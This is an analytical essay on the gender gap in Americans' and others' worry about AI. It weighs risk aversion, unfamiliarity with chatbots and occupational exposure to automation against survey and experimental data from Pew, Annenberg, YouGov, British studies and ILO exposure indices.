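The two explanations differ most in what they predict for a company that is certain not to gain jobs. If women object to uncertainty, men and women should agree about that company too, but if women mind job losses more than men do, the gap should be widest there. A range that stops at 30% leaves out this case. Another way to separate the explanations would be to compare a company that will certainly gain 100 jobs with one that has an even chance of gaining 200 or none, which is the lottery question with jobs in place of dollars.

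Dawson (2023), in *Gender differences in optimism, loss aversion and attitudes towards risk*, similarly divides a person's assessment of a risk into how probable the bad outcome seems and how painful it would be, and uses British panel data to examine how much each contributes to the difference between men and women. In everyday speech, "risk-averse" includes people who find losses especially painful, and the experiment supports the hypothesis in this broad sense. It offers less support for the narrower claim that women want certainty for its own sake.

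### Exposure, education and "don't know"

Borwein and colleagues attribute the gap partly to risk aversion. They also argue that women have more to lose, because more of them work in administrative, clerical and service jobs that AI could disrupt. They measure exposure mainly by education, assuming that more educated people will adapt more easily. In supplementary analyses, they use a measure of each occupation's exposure to automation and AI, and find that women's jobs are more exposed than those of men with the same level of education.

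People without a university degree rated AI as riskier than people with one did, and women rated it as riskier than men did in both groups. Fortune (2026) reports that women also saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to assist them in their jobs or to automate those jobs.

The Brighter Side of News reports that risk-averse women rated AI as riskier overall, but that exposure made somewhat more difference to risk-averse men. If exposure and risk aversion reinforced each other, women with both should be the most worried, and their worry should depend heavily on their exposure. Instead, risk-averse women were relatively worried whatever their education, which fits a general wariness better than a calculation about their own jobs. So does the result for the company with guaranteed gains, because a clerk can lose her job even when the company adds more jobs than it cuts.

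However, education is a weak measure of exposure because it is also correlated with income, knowledge of AI and trust in institutions. Graduates' lower ratings could therefore have several causes, and judging whether exposure matters requires other evidence on jobs.

The researchers also asked people to describe AI's risks and benefits in their own words, then used a statistical method to sort the answers into topics based on which words tended to occur together. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they weren't sure or there were none. Men more often mentioned efficiency, productivity and advances in medicine and science. Women put more emphasis on job displacement as a risk.

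These answers suggest another possible cause of the gender gap. The main question asks whether the risks outweigh the benefits, so someone who can't think of any benefits may well agree even if she has an ordinary tolerance for risk. She might see no benefits because she has used the technology less, or because she has recognized that its advertising is exaggerated.

### Are women more risk-averse at all?

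Economists disagree about how much men and women differ in their attitudes to risk. Croson and Gneezy's *Gender Differences in Preferences* (2009), an influential review of experiments, concluded that women are generally more risk-averse than men, though possibly not among managers and professionals. Julie Nelson challenged this in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2015), which calculated effect sizes from published studies and found that the differences were often small and that men and women overlapped heavily. In Nelson's view, researchers had treated modest differences between averages as a trait of women in general.

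Filippin and Crosetto's *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (2016) is a bigger problem for the AI study because it examines how researchers measure risk aversion. They collected data from 54 experiments with about 7,000 participants, all using a task in which people choose between a safer gamble and a riskier one as the odds change. Fewer than 10% of the experiments found a gender difference, though pooling the data revealed a very small one. Filippin and Crosetto found that gender differences tend to appear in tasks that offer a completely safe option and keep the probabilities fixed.

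The lottery question in the AI study has both of these features, since it offers a certain $1,000 and the odds in the gamble are always 50%. It may be measuring a preference for certainty, which is more common among women, rather than a general dislike of risk. This would fit Magistro's interpretation of the experiment quite well, since the gap there also closed when the good result was guaranteed. But it would also make the explanation harder to extend to dangers where nothing is guaranteed.

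Guessing can also distort measures of risk aversion. Petrova (2026), in *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing*, describes a large study of children in which boys seemed to take more risks than girls until economists allowed for mistakes and random answers. If most people prefer the safe option, people who guess will choose the risky one more often than average, so whichever sex guesses more will seem to take more risks. In the invented example above, men and women have identical preferences, but 25% of men and 15% of women click at random. As a result, 72.5% of men and 75.5% of women would choose the certain $1,000. That gap is only 3 points, so guessing at those rates is unlikely to explain a large one. The findings in children also may not apply to adults.

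### Other hazards and the "white male effect"

Older research gives some support to the prediction that women will worry more about most hazards. For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz asked about 1,500 Americans to rate 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. Women rated the dangers higher than men did. But when they also divided people by race, white men gave lower average ratings than white women, nonwhite women and nonwhite men. Nonwhite men and women differed much less from each other.

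This became known as the white male effect, although it came mostly from the roughly 30% of white men who gave extremely low ratings. The rest were not very different from other people. The 30% tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative, and they had more trust in experts and institutions. Finucane and colleagues broadly confirmed the pattern in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), using a new survey with extra interviews among minority groups. They pointed to differences in power, status and trust as likely causes.

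If a general female aversion to risk explained the gender gap, the gap should be about as wide among nonwhite Americans as among white Americans. The white male effect is a reason to ask instead why some men worry so little.

Pew's 2026 figures are compatible with a small group of unusually optimistic men. The middle column shows what men's answers would be if 12% of them always expected AI to be good for society and the other 88% answered exactly as women do:

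| Expected impact on society | Women | Men, with 12% always positive | Men, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| Equally both | 31% | 27% | 30% |
| Negative | 43% | 38% | 36% |
| Not sure | 15% | 13% | 12% |

The model's estimates are all within 3 points of the actual figures. But a milder difference spread across all men would fit nearly as well, so the fit shows only that a small group could be responsible.

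The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 44% of women and 23% of men were "mostly concerned", is harder to explain this way. Even if 30% of men could never be mostly concerned about anything, only a third of the remaining men would have chosen that answer, still 11 points below the share of women. To explain the whole gap, the unworried group would have to include nearly half of all men, rather than a small subgroup. A better test would split answers by gender and race together.

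Research on specific threats also counts against a general dislike of risk as the explanation. In Maryland, men were as concerned as women about identity theft and misinformation. In Britain, men mentioned nuclear weapons more often as a possible cause of extinction. In Uğur and Dursun's Turkish sample, women scored higher on a "technoparanoia" scale (3.49 to 3.27), but men were more anxious about interacting with AI (2.91 to 2.70). A general dislike of risk should push all of these in the same direction. Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that other influences sometimes outweigh this dislike. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

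### Identity and real danger

In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that the white male effect arises because people tend to dismiss claims of danger that threaten activities on which their standing in their group depends. A man who takes pride in owning guns or running a factory has a reason to doubt that guns or factories do much harm. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, the men most sceptical of such dangers were white men who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom over equality and collective responsibility.

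The same could be true of AI. Men dominate the technology industry, and some men who have never worked in it may still identify with its founders or with progress in general. They might take a warning about AI as criticism of people they admire. Women with the same tolerance for risk would have less reason to reject the warning.

Early evidence on politics doesn't fit this very well. The unworried white men of 1994 were mostly conservative, but in Castelo and Ward's 2021 study, each standard deviation of conservatism was associated with 0.14 standard deviations more perceived risk for medical AI and 0.22 more for driverless cars. By 2026 liberals were more worried than conservatives, at least about extinction, so AI may be turning into a more typical political issue. Political ideology is also only a rough proxy for the values Kahan and colleagues measured.

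Another objection is that the term "risk aversion" makes a reasonable judgement sound like a personality trait. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that women are "risk aware" instead. Women may face more danger from AI, for instance from sexually explicit deepfakes. A person who avoids a gamble because she stands to lose more than others is not necessarily more averse to risk.

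*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) used surveys of about 9,000 British adults from 2023 and 2024. It found that the gender gap in generative AI use was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Stephany and Duszynski interpret women's caution as a potentially reasonable response to documented harms, and see no reason to treat men's lower concern as the norm.

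Stephany and Duszynski's figures can't show which sex has the more accurate view of the risks. Men face environmental dangers too, so greater personal exposure doesn't explain why a woman who worries about the environment would use AI less. Stephany and Duszynski also cite Enock and colleagues (2024), who found that women were more afraid of harm online than men despite similar exposure to it. Men and women may therefore respond differently to the same danger, whether or not "aversion" is a fair name for that difference.

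### From jobs to extinction

In the experiment on jobs, the gender gap closed when people were guaranteed a benefit. Nobody can guarantee that AI won't cause extinction. Even the strongest safety case for a powerful AI system would leave some chance of disaster, and giving up AI wouldn't remove the dangers of pandemics or nuclear war, which AI might reduce or increase. People must therefore choose between uncertain futures, and Filippin and Crosetto found little difference between men and women in laboratory gambles without a safe option.

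However, many respondents probably regard a pause in AI development as the safe option, equivalent to the certain $1,000. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, women were 10 points more likely than men to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, as we would expect if women had a stronger preference for safe options. But women were no more likely than men to support government safety testing, which should also appeal to cautious people, and more women were undecided.

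Risk aversion also needn't affect every answer about extinction, because it changes how much people mind a chance of disaster, not how large they think the chance is. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with YouGov's 2025 survey, which asked about likelihood and found that 17% of women and 16% of men chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. A similar result on a question about concern would be much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

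Even a large difference in how much people mind extinction might have little effect on whether they accept AI. Suppose someone accepts it as long as the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. If p is the probability of extinction, B the value of the benefits and L the size of the loss, the condition is:

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L)

Someone who weighs human extinction 99 times as heavily as the benefits of advanced AI would accept any risk below 1%. Someone who minds extinction twice as much would accept a risk of up to about 0.5%. The two disagree only if they think the probability lies between 0.5% and 1%. Public estimates of the risk vary so widely that few people are likely to fall in the range where the extra aversion changes the decision. These weights are invented, and many people would reject the idea of weighing human survival against other benefits.

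The lottery question is also a poor guide to attitudes toward extinction risk because it involves an even chance of winning money, while many people think of extinction as a small chance of losing everything. People who buy both lottery tickets and fire insurance seek risk with one and avoid it with the other. Similarly, a man who would toss a coin for $2,000 might refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction as firmly as anyone.

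To test whether a general dislike of risk explains the gender gap in concern about extinction, a pollster would need to ask people how likely they think extinction is and how concerned they are, then compare concern among men and women who gave the same likelihood. YouGov's follow-up poll of April 2023 asked the same people both questions. About 440 of them thought AI was likely to end the human race, enough to detect a gender gap in concern of about 9 points or more, before allowing for weighting.

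## Does unfamiliarity with AI explain the gaps?

Many people are nervous about a machine until they have used it for a while. If the same is true of AI, women may worry more than men because they have used it less. In that case, the gap in worry should shrink as women catch up in use, and at any one time the people who know AI best should worry least.

Familiarity can mean using AI, understanding it or feeling confident with it, and these don't always go together. A clerk may use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. Surveys usually ask people to rate their own understanding instead of testing it, so a modest expert can score below a confident beginner.

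Pew's survey of February 2026 covered use, awareness and confidence. The table combines Pew Research Center's figures for men and women with those of Gottfried and colleagues for each age group:

| | Men | Women | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 50% | 47% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 27% | 20% | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 55% | 41% | 61% | 52% | 43% | 36% |
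| Extremely or very confident using chatbots | 22% | 15% | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| Expect AI to be negative for society | 36% | 43% | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

Men are more familiar with AI than women on every measure and less negative about it, as the unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts. But adults under 30, who are far more familiar with AI than those 65 and over on the same measures, are the most negative group.

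Income fits the unfamiliarity explanation better. The appendix to Pew Research Center's full report shows that 60% of upper-income adults have heard a lot about AI, compared with 44% of lower-income adults, and the upper-income group is also more hopeful. However, people with high incomes have other reasons to be hopeful.

### The gap in use has nearly closed

In the summer of 2024, 39% of American men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026, the 11-point gap had narrowed to 3 points, about the size of its margin of error. Pew changed its question in between, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, but the new wording is unlikely to have removed a gap of this size.

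The gap in optimism did not narrow with the gap in use. In 2024, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected a positive impact on society. If the gap in use had caused the whole gap in optimism, the gap in optimism should have shrunk from 10 points to about 3. Instead it was 11 points, and sampling error is unlikely to account for the difference.

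This counts against the idea that chatbot use explains everything, but use could still explain part of the gap. To estimate how large a part, we need to know how much users and non-users differ. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has useful figures from a probability panel. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. It asked what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years:

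| Use of AI in the past month | Positive, spring | Negative, spring | Positive, summer | Negative, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 46% | 9% | 54% |
| Light (once to a few times) | 15% | 47% | 14% | 40% |
| Heavy (many times or almost daily) | 23% | 34% | 29% | 29% |

Heavy users are more favourable than non-users. In the summer, the gap in negative answers was 25 points, well above its margin of error of about 10 points. In the spring, light users were as negative as non-users, though 23% of non-users weren't sure.

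The published tables don't split these answers by gender. If views depended only on use, and Pew's daily, occasional and non-users thought as Annenberg's heavy, light and non-users did in the summer, about 16% of men and 14% of women would expect a positive impact, and 44% of men and 45% of women a negative one. Differences in use would produce a gap of roughly 1 point in each answer, while Pew's actual gaps in views of AI's impact on society are 11 and 7 points.

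The two surveys are only loosely comparable, since Annenberg asked about AI of any kind. A steeper relationship between use and optimism would explain only a little more of the gap. When YouGov (2025) polled 1,112 citizens that June, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society. Among everyone else, the figure works out at about 14%. Even if the full 37-point difference applied to daily users, men's 7-point lead in daily use would account for less than 3 points of the gap in optimism.

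With effects of this size, the closing gap in use should have narrowed the attitude gap by only 2 or 3 points between 2024 and 2026, too little for Pew's surveys to detect. Using AI may well make people somewhat more favourable, but it can't be the main reason men are more favourable than women.

Men and women who use chatbots also report different experiences. About 70% of male users and 53% of female users think chatbots help their productivity, and about 44% and 32%, respectively, are extremely or very confident in using them (calculated by dividing Pew's figures by the share of users in each group). Men use chatbots more often, which may explain some of the difference, and men and women may also have different tasks for them. Whatever the reason, women who have tried chatbots and found them not much help aren't unfamiliar with them.

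### More use and more worry among the young

In 2024 the hypothesis would have passed a test on age. Older Americans had used chatbots least and were the most concerned about AI. In a poll of 1,110 citizens late that year, YouGov found that 53% of adults under 30 thought AI's overall effect on society was positive, compared with 31% of older adults. Two years later the test gives a different result. The last column uses Pew's yearly question on whether people are more concerned than excited:

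| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Change in use | Change in concern, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +11 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +20 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 | −9 |
| 65+ | 12% | 23% | +11 | 0 |

Use rose by the same 11 points among the youngest and oldest adults, but concern rose sharply among the youngest and did not rise among the oldest. Only the 50-to-64 group fits the hypothesis. Other things also changed in those two years, so the table can't rule out a calming effect from use. If there is one, something else outweighed it among the under-30s.

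The Annenberg figures give a similar result at a single point in time. In the summer survey, 34% of people 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of those under 30. If views depended only on use, 42% of the oldest group and 38% of the youngest would have expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. The actual shares were 30% and 47%, so differences in use predict a small age gap in the wrong direction.

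Non-users are the most negative about AI, yet the age group with the most non-users is the least negative. Both can be true because a pattern among individuals needn't hold between groups. Young adults who use AI can be more favourable than young adults who don't, even though young adults overall are warier than older adults.

Experience with chatbots may even give young people reasons to worry. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults under 30 said that using chatbots hurts their creativity, while 25% said it helps. Among users, about 30% of those under 30 saw harm to their creativity, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 9% of those 65 and over. Young users are more likely to be studying or learning a trade, so they may lose more by letting a chatbot do the work.

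### Heavy users see more benefits, but many of the same dangers

Annenberg also asked about AI's impact on particular areas of life. The medical figures come from the spring survey and the rest from the summer:

| Expected impact | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research: positive | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Education and skills: positive | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Education and skills: negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
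| Children's safety online: negative | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs: negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security: negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are more than twice as likely as non-users to expect AI to benefit medical research, and three times as likely to expect it to benefit education. But people who use AI almost every day are as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as people who never use it. If unfamiliarity caused these two worries, regular users should be less worried.

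Fear of losing one's own job shows no clear pattern either. In the spring, among people who were working, about 46% of non-users, 38% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. With only about 110 working non-users, none of these differences is larger than sampling error.

The gender gap slightly resembles the gap between users and non-users, because men and women also differ more in hope than in fear on Pew's questions about the next 20 years. But in Maryland, the gender gap was widest on job losses, an issue on which heavy users and non-users agree.

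### Which comes first, use or opinion?

Users may view AI more favourably because using it reassured them, or because they already liked the idea before they tried it. When Pew asked non-users why they don't use chatbots, 83% cited lack of interest, 79% concern about their personal information and 76% distrust of the answers (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Only 55% cited not knowing how to use a chatbot, and just 29% said this was a major reason. About two thirds said they were unlikely to start within a year.

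These answers suggest that many people avoid AI because of their opinions about it, so some of the difference between users and non-users existed before the users tried it. But people aren't always good at explaining their own habits, and distrust is easier to admit than not knowing how to use AI.

An experiment can separate the two directions by randomly assigning who uses AI. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) did this in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. In April 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot, some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the others didn't. The conversation reduced fear of that chatbot and made people more realistic about its abilities. It also reduced fear of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones.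 It didn't change people's hopes for AI's effect on society.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a similar test two months later on 402 Americans from Prolific. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to chat with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering questions about AI. The chat made no significant difference to their general attitudes.

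Both experiments were small, so Schmidt and colleagues could easily have missed an effect size below about 0.4, and Guingrich and Graziano one below about 0.3. Ten minutes of use is also a poor substitute for two years of daily use. But if people feared AI simply because they had never used it, their first use should have had the largest effect.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, so it could check whether those who started using AI between the two became more favourable towards it or were already favourable. Its published report gives only average changes.

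### Worried women and worried men in Britain

Stephany and Duszynski reverse the usual explanation, arguing that women use AI less than men partly because they worry more about its effects on society. Their data come from a British government survey of 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 different adults in 2024. Over the two years, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes.

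They then compared men and women who named particular risks. These figures, from their appendix, show the share of each group using AI at least weekly:

| Group | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15% | 20% | 6 |
| Sees a risk to mental health | 14% | 33% | 19 |
| Sees a risk to data privacy | 12% | 21% | 9 |
| Sees a risk to the climate | 19% | 28% | 9 |
| Sees a risk to jobs | 12% | 19% | 7 |

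The gap is widest by far among people concerned about mental health (the main text gives 16.8 points, which is still very wide). That group has 490 people, so the margin of error is about 7 or 8 points, and the gap is almost certainly wider there than overall. The gap among people concerned about climate is based on only 426 people and could easily be the same as the overall gap.

Stephany and Duszynski describe these results as a sign that worried women hold back, but in the table, women concerned about mental health use AI about as much as other women. The gender gap among people with this concern is wide because the men who share it use AI much more than other men. Women who see a risk to the climate use AI slightly more than women in general. Only women concerned about privacy or jobs use it less, by about 3 points.

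Part of the argument may still hold once age is taken into account. If people who worry about AI and mental health tend to be young, 14% is a low figure, because around a quarter of women under 35 in the survey use AI weekly. Comparing worried and unworried women of the same age would settle this. The even wider gaps in some combined groups, such as 45.7 points among people who are concerned about mental health and say they understand AI well, are weaker evidence, because Stephany and Duszynski report groups with as few as 50 people, for which the margin of error is around 25 points.

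They also trained separate statistical models for men and women in three age bands to predict who uses AI often. Concern about risks was the second most useful predictor for women aged 18 to 35 and the fifth for men of that age. But these rankings measure how much a trait helps the prediction, not whether it goes with more or less use. The models were also fairly weak. Given one frequent user and one other person, they would correctly identify the frequent user between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

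### A panel made of strangers

The most quoted result from the British study compares women aged 18 to 35 with different levels of optimism about AI's effect on society. AI use is 14% among the less optimistic women and 34% among the more optimistic. Each participant answered only once, so the result doesn't show that women became more optimistic and then started using AI.

Stephany and Duszynski matched each person from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same gender and similar age, education and occupation. Suppose Priya, a 27-year-old graduate in an office job, said in the 2023 survey that AI would be bad for society and that she didn't use it. Her match in 2024 is Hannah, also a 27-year-old graduate in an office job, who is optimistic about AI and uses it every week. The analysis treats the pair as one woman whose optimism and use both increased, but Hannah may already have been optimistic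 and using AI regularly in 2023.

Matching does remove some false explanations. If graduates were both more optimistic and more likely to use AI, a simple comparison of optimists with everyone else would partly reflect education. Matching avoids this by comparing people with the same education, like Priya and Hannah. It can't remove differences the survey didn't record, such as an interest in gadgets or a boss who insists on AI. It also can't show whether optimism led people to use AI or using AI made them optimistic. Stephany and Duszynski say their results aren't causal.

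Men's use rose from 22% to 38% with higher optimism. This 16-point rise wasn't statistically significant, while the women's 20-point rise was, but that doesn't mean the two rises differ significantly from each other, and they are only 4 points apart. The gap between the men's and women's rises is larger for self-rated understanding of AI, where use went from 19% to 46% among men and from 18% to 31% among women. If women respond less to greater understanding, training courses could widen the gap in use.

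The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Stephany and Duszynski repeated the matching 100 times and based the intervals on how much the results varied. If each repetition only drew new pairs from the same respondents, the intervals reflect the randomness of the pairing but leave out the larger uncertainty from which people happened to answer the survey.

### Knowing about AI and feeling informed

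The best support for the hypothesis comes from Italy. Russo and colleagues asked 335 adults, nearly all Italian and on average 30 years old, about their anxiety, attitudes, use and knowledge. The effect sizes below come from their published averages:

| Measure | Men | Women | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about AI (1–7) | 3.52 | 4.00 | 0.4 |
| Positive attitudes (1–5) | 3.40 | 2.97 | 0.6 |
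| Use of AI (1–7) | 4.37 | 3.21 | 0.6 |
| Self-rated knowledge (1–7) | 4.17 | 2.99 | 0.8 |

The widest gap is in how much people think they know about AI. People who used it more, or felt better informed about it, were less anxious. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that the anxiety gap between men and women with the same use and self-rated knowledge would be about 0.13 points, compared with 0.48 overall. A gap of 0.13 points is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

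This result supports the hypothesis much more strongly than anything in the American data, but part of it may come from the questionnaire. One item on the anxiety scale is "Learning how an AI technique/product works makes me anxious." People who feel ignorant about AI are likely to agree with that whether or not they think AI is dangerous. The participants were also volunteers. And if anxious people avoid AI, adjusting for use removes too much of the gap. In Uğur and Dursun's Turkish sample, AI users were more anxious than non-users.

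Russo and colleagues also found that, with age, use and self-rated knowledge held constant, the gender gap in positive attitudes narrows at high levels of anxiety. In their model, women with fairly low anxiety (one standard deviation below average) score about 0.36 points lower on the five-point attitude scale than men with the same level of anxiety. At one standard deviation above average, the difference is almost nil, because enthusiasm falls with anxiety much more steeply among men than among women. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain why women who aren't anxious, and who say they use and understand AI as much as men do, still like it less.

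Knowledge seems to go with favourable views of AI in one American study and with concern in another. In Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, people more familiar with technology viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

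The two studies measured different things. Guingrich and Graziano used the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale, which is largely about whether people enjoy exploring new technology. Unsurprisingly, people who like technology also like AI. YouGov asked how much people knew about AI in particular, and its other question was about extinction. People can fear extinction from AI without having a low opinion of it.

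YouGov's result is also fragile. Only 12% of respondents, or about 133 people, said they knew a great deal about AI. They were about 15 points more likely to be concerned than everyone else, with a margin of error of 9 points before allowing for weighting. If "a great deal" and "very concerned" were the first options, 20 careless respondents (less than 2% of the sample) clicking the top answer to both questions would raise the gap from 6 points to 15.

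Professional expertise is a more reliable sign of familiarity with AI. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences, and 63% of the men but 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. The gap was 27 points, compared with 10 among the public, and the effect size was about twice as large. Experts of both sexes were more favourable than the public, so expertise may go with more optimism but also a wider gap between men and women. However, the conferences ranged from technical research to ethics and social science, and if the women more often worked on AI's harms, some of the gap would come from their field.

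Male and female engineering students may see a similar risk of catastrophe from AI. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports 664 students' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimates were sharply divided but had no significant link with gender. The students' similar training could explain this, but that explanation may not be needed, since men and women in the general public were also about equally likely to name AI as a probable cause of extinction.

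## Does exposure to job loss explain the gaps?

Even with the same attitude to risk and the same experience with chatbots, a payroll clerk would have more reason to fear AI than a bricklayer, because AI can already do much of the clerk's work. If such differences shape opinion, people should worry more when AI threatens their own jobs, and groups whose jobs are more exposed should worry more than other groups.

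### How a job gets its score

Occupational exposure is how far AI could do or change the tasks of a job. Most scores start from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software and 0 if it couldn't do it at all. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, then average a job's task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each:

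exposure = sum of (share of working time × task score)

Here is the calculation for two jobs, with invented tasks and hours:

| Job | Task | Share of time | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Answering routine questions by email | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Payroll clerk | Processing timesheets in the company's system | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Payroll clerk | Settling disputes in person | 20% | 0 | 0 |
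| Bricklayer | Laying bricks and mixing mortar | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Bricklayer | Writing quotes | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Bricklayer | Ordering through a supplier's system | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The clerk scores 0.55 and the bricklayer about 0.13. The clerk's score would be 0.30 if tasks that need extra software got no credit, and 0.80 if they got full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give. On the 2023 scores, 5.5 million Americans work in occupations above 0.5 if such tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit and 74.1 million if they get full credit.

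A score of 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of payroll clerks will lose their jobs. If AI halved the time for the clerk's first two tasks, it would free 40% of her week. An office of ten could then run the same payroll with six clerks, or keep all ten and use the freed time for other work. The exposure score is the same whether AI replaces workers, as in the first case, or assists them, as in the second.

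A 2026 measure from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tries to separate work that AI takes over from work it assists with, based on how people use Claude at work. A task counts in full if users hand it over completely and half if they work on it with Claude. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of American workers score zero, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics. The measure covers only how people use AI, and employers could respond to either kind of use by cutting staff.

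### Women and graduates are more exposed

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, published an index of exposure to generative AI in 2025. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that women and clerical workers face the highest risk of AI transforming their roles. In rich countries, jobs in the highest-risk category make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*.

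A newer ILO brief, from March 2026, finds women more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it covers (Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026)). Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* puts 16% of women's jobs and 3% of men's at highest risk, but these are probably shares of female-dominated and male-dominated occupations, not of individual workers. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) also finds women more exposed in most of 138 countries. The largest exceptions are places where many women work in farming and other less exposed jobs. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) breaks down the gap and shows that it comes mainly from which jobs men and women hold.

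Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with those with an exposure score of zero. The exposed group was older, its share of women was 16 percentage points higher, and its average pay was 47% higher. People with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of the exposed group and 4.5% of the other. If worry followed exposure, women, older workers and people with graduate degrees should be the most worried.

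Women's greater exposure is less certain than these figures suggest. When Mouchel and colleagues gave their models recent news and research about AI and adjusted the results to fit actual use of Claude, estimated exposure rose in law and finance but fell especially far in office support and health care, where many women work. The gender gap is therefore probably narrower on their index, though they don't report results by gender.

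These scores also leave out robots and driverless trucks, which threaten jobs held mostly by men. eTrade for all's *New ILO brief explains what AI exposure indicators reveal about jobs* notes that older measures of automation rated routine, lower-skilled work as most at risk. A survey respondent asked about "AI" could be thinking of the threats these scores measure or the ones they leave out.

### Fewer jobs, but not mine

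The March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University Poll separates fear for jobs in general from fear for one's own. It asked 1,397 adults what AI would do to the number of job opportunities. It also asked the 800 who were employed how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete:

| Group | Expect fewer jobs | Very or somewhat concerned about own job (employed only) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 30% |
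| Gen Z | 81% | 26% |
| Millennials | 71% | 34% |
| Generation X | 67% | 25% |
| Baby boomers | 66% | 35% |
| Men | 65% | 23% |
| Women | 74% | 39% |
| Four-year degree | 73% | 30% |
| No four-year degree | 68% | 30% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% |

Both fears had grown since April 2025, when 56% expected fewer jobs and 21% of workers were concerned about their own. White-collar and blue-collar workers are about equally likely to expect fewer jobs, though white-collar work is far more exposed. White-collar workers are 10 points more likely to be concerned about their own jobs, as exposure predicts, but that gap is only slightly larger than its likely margin of error.

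*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Some of this gap may come from pooling the countries, because the Indian sample was unusually white-collar and unusually concerned about automation. Still, people seem to have a rough idea of how exposed their own work is.

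### Clerical work and the gender gap

In Quinnipiac's poll, employed women are 16 points more likely than employed men to fear for their own job, about twice the margin of error for that gap. This fits the ILO's figures on clerical work. But whether a job is white-collar or blue-collar explains little of the gap. If 80% of working women and 60% of working men had white-collar jobs, the 10-point difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers would produce a gender gap of only 2 points. Finer categories might explain more, since white-collar jobs include both clerks and chief executives.

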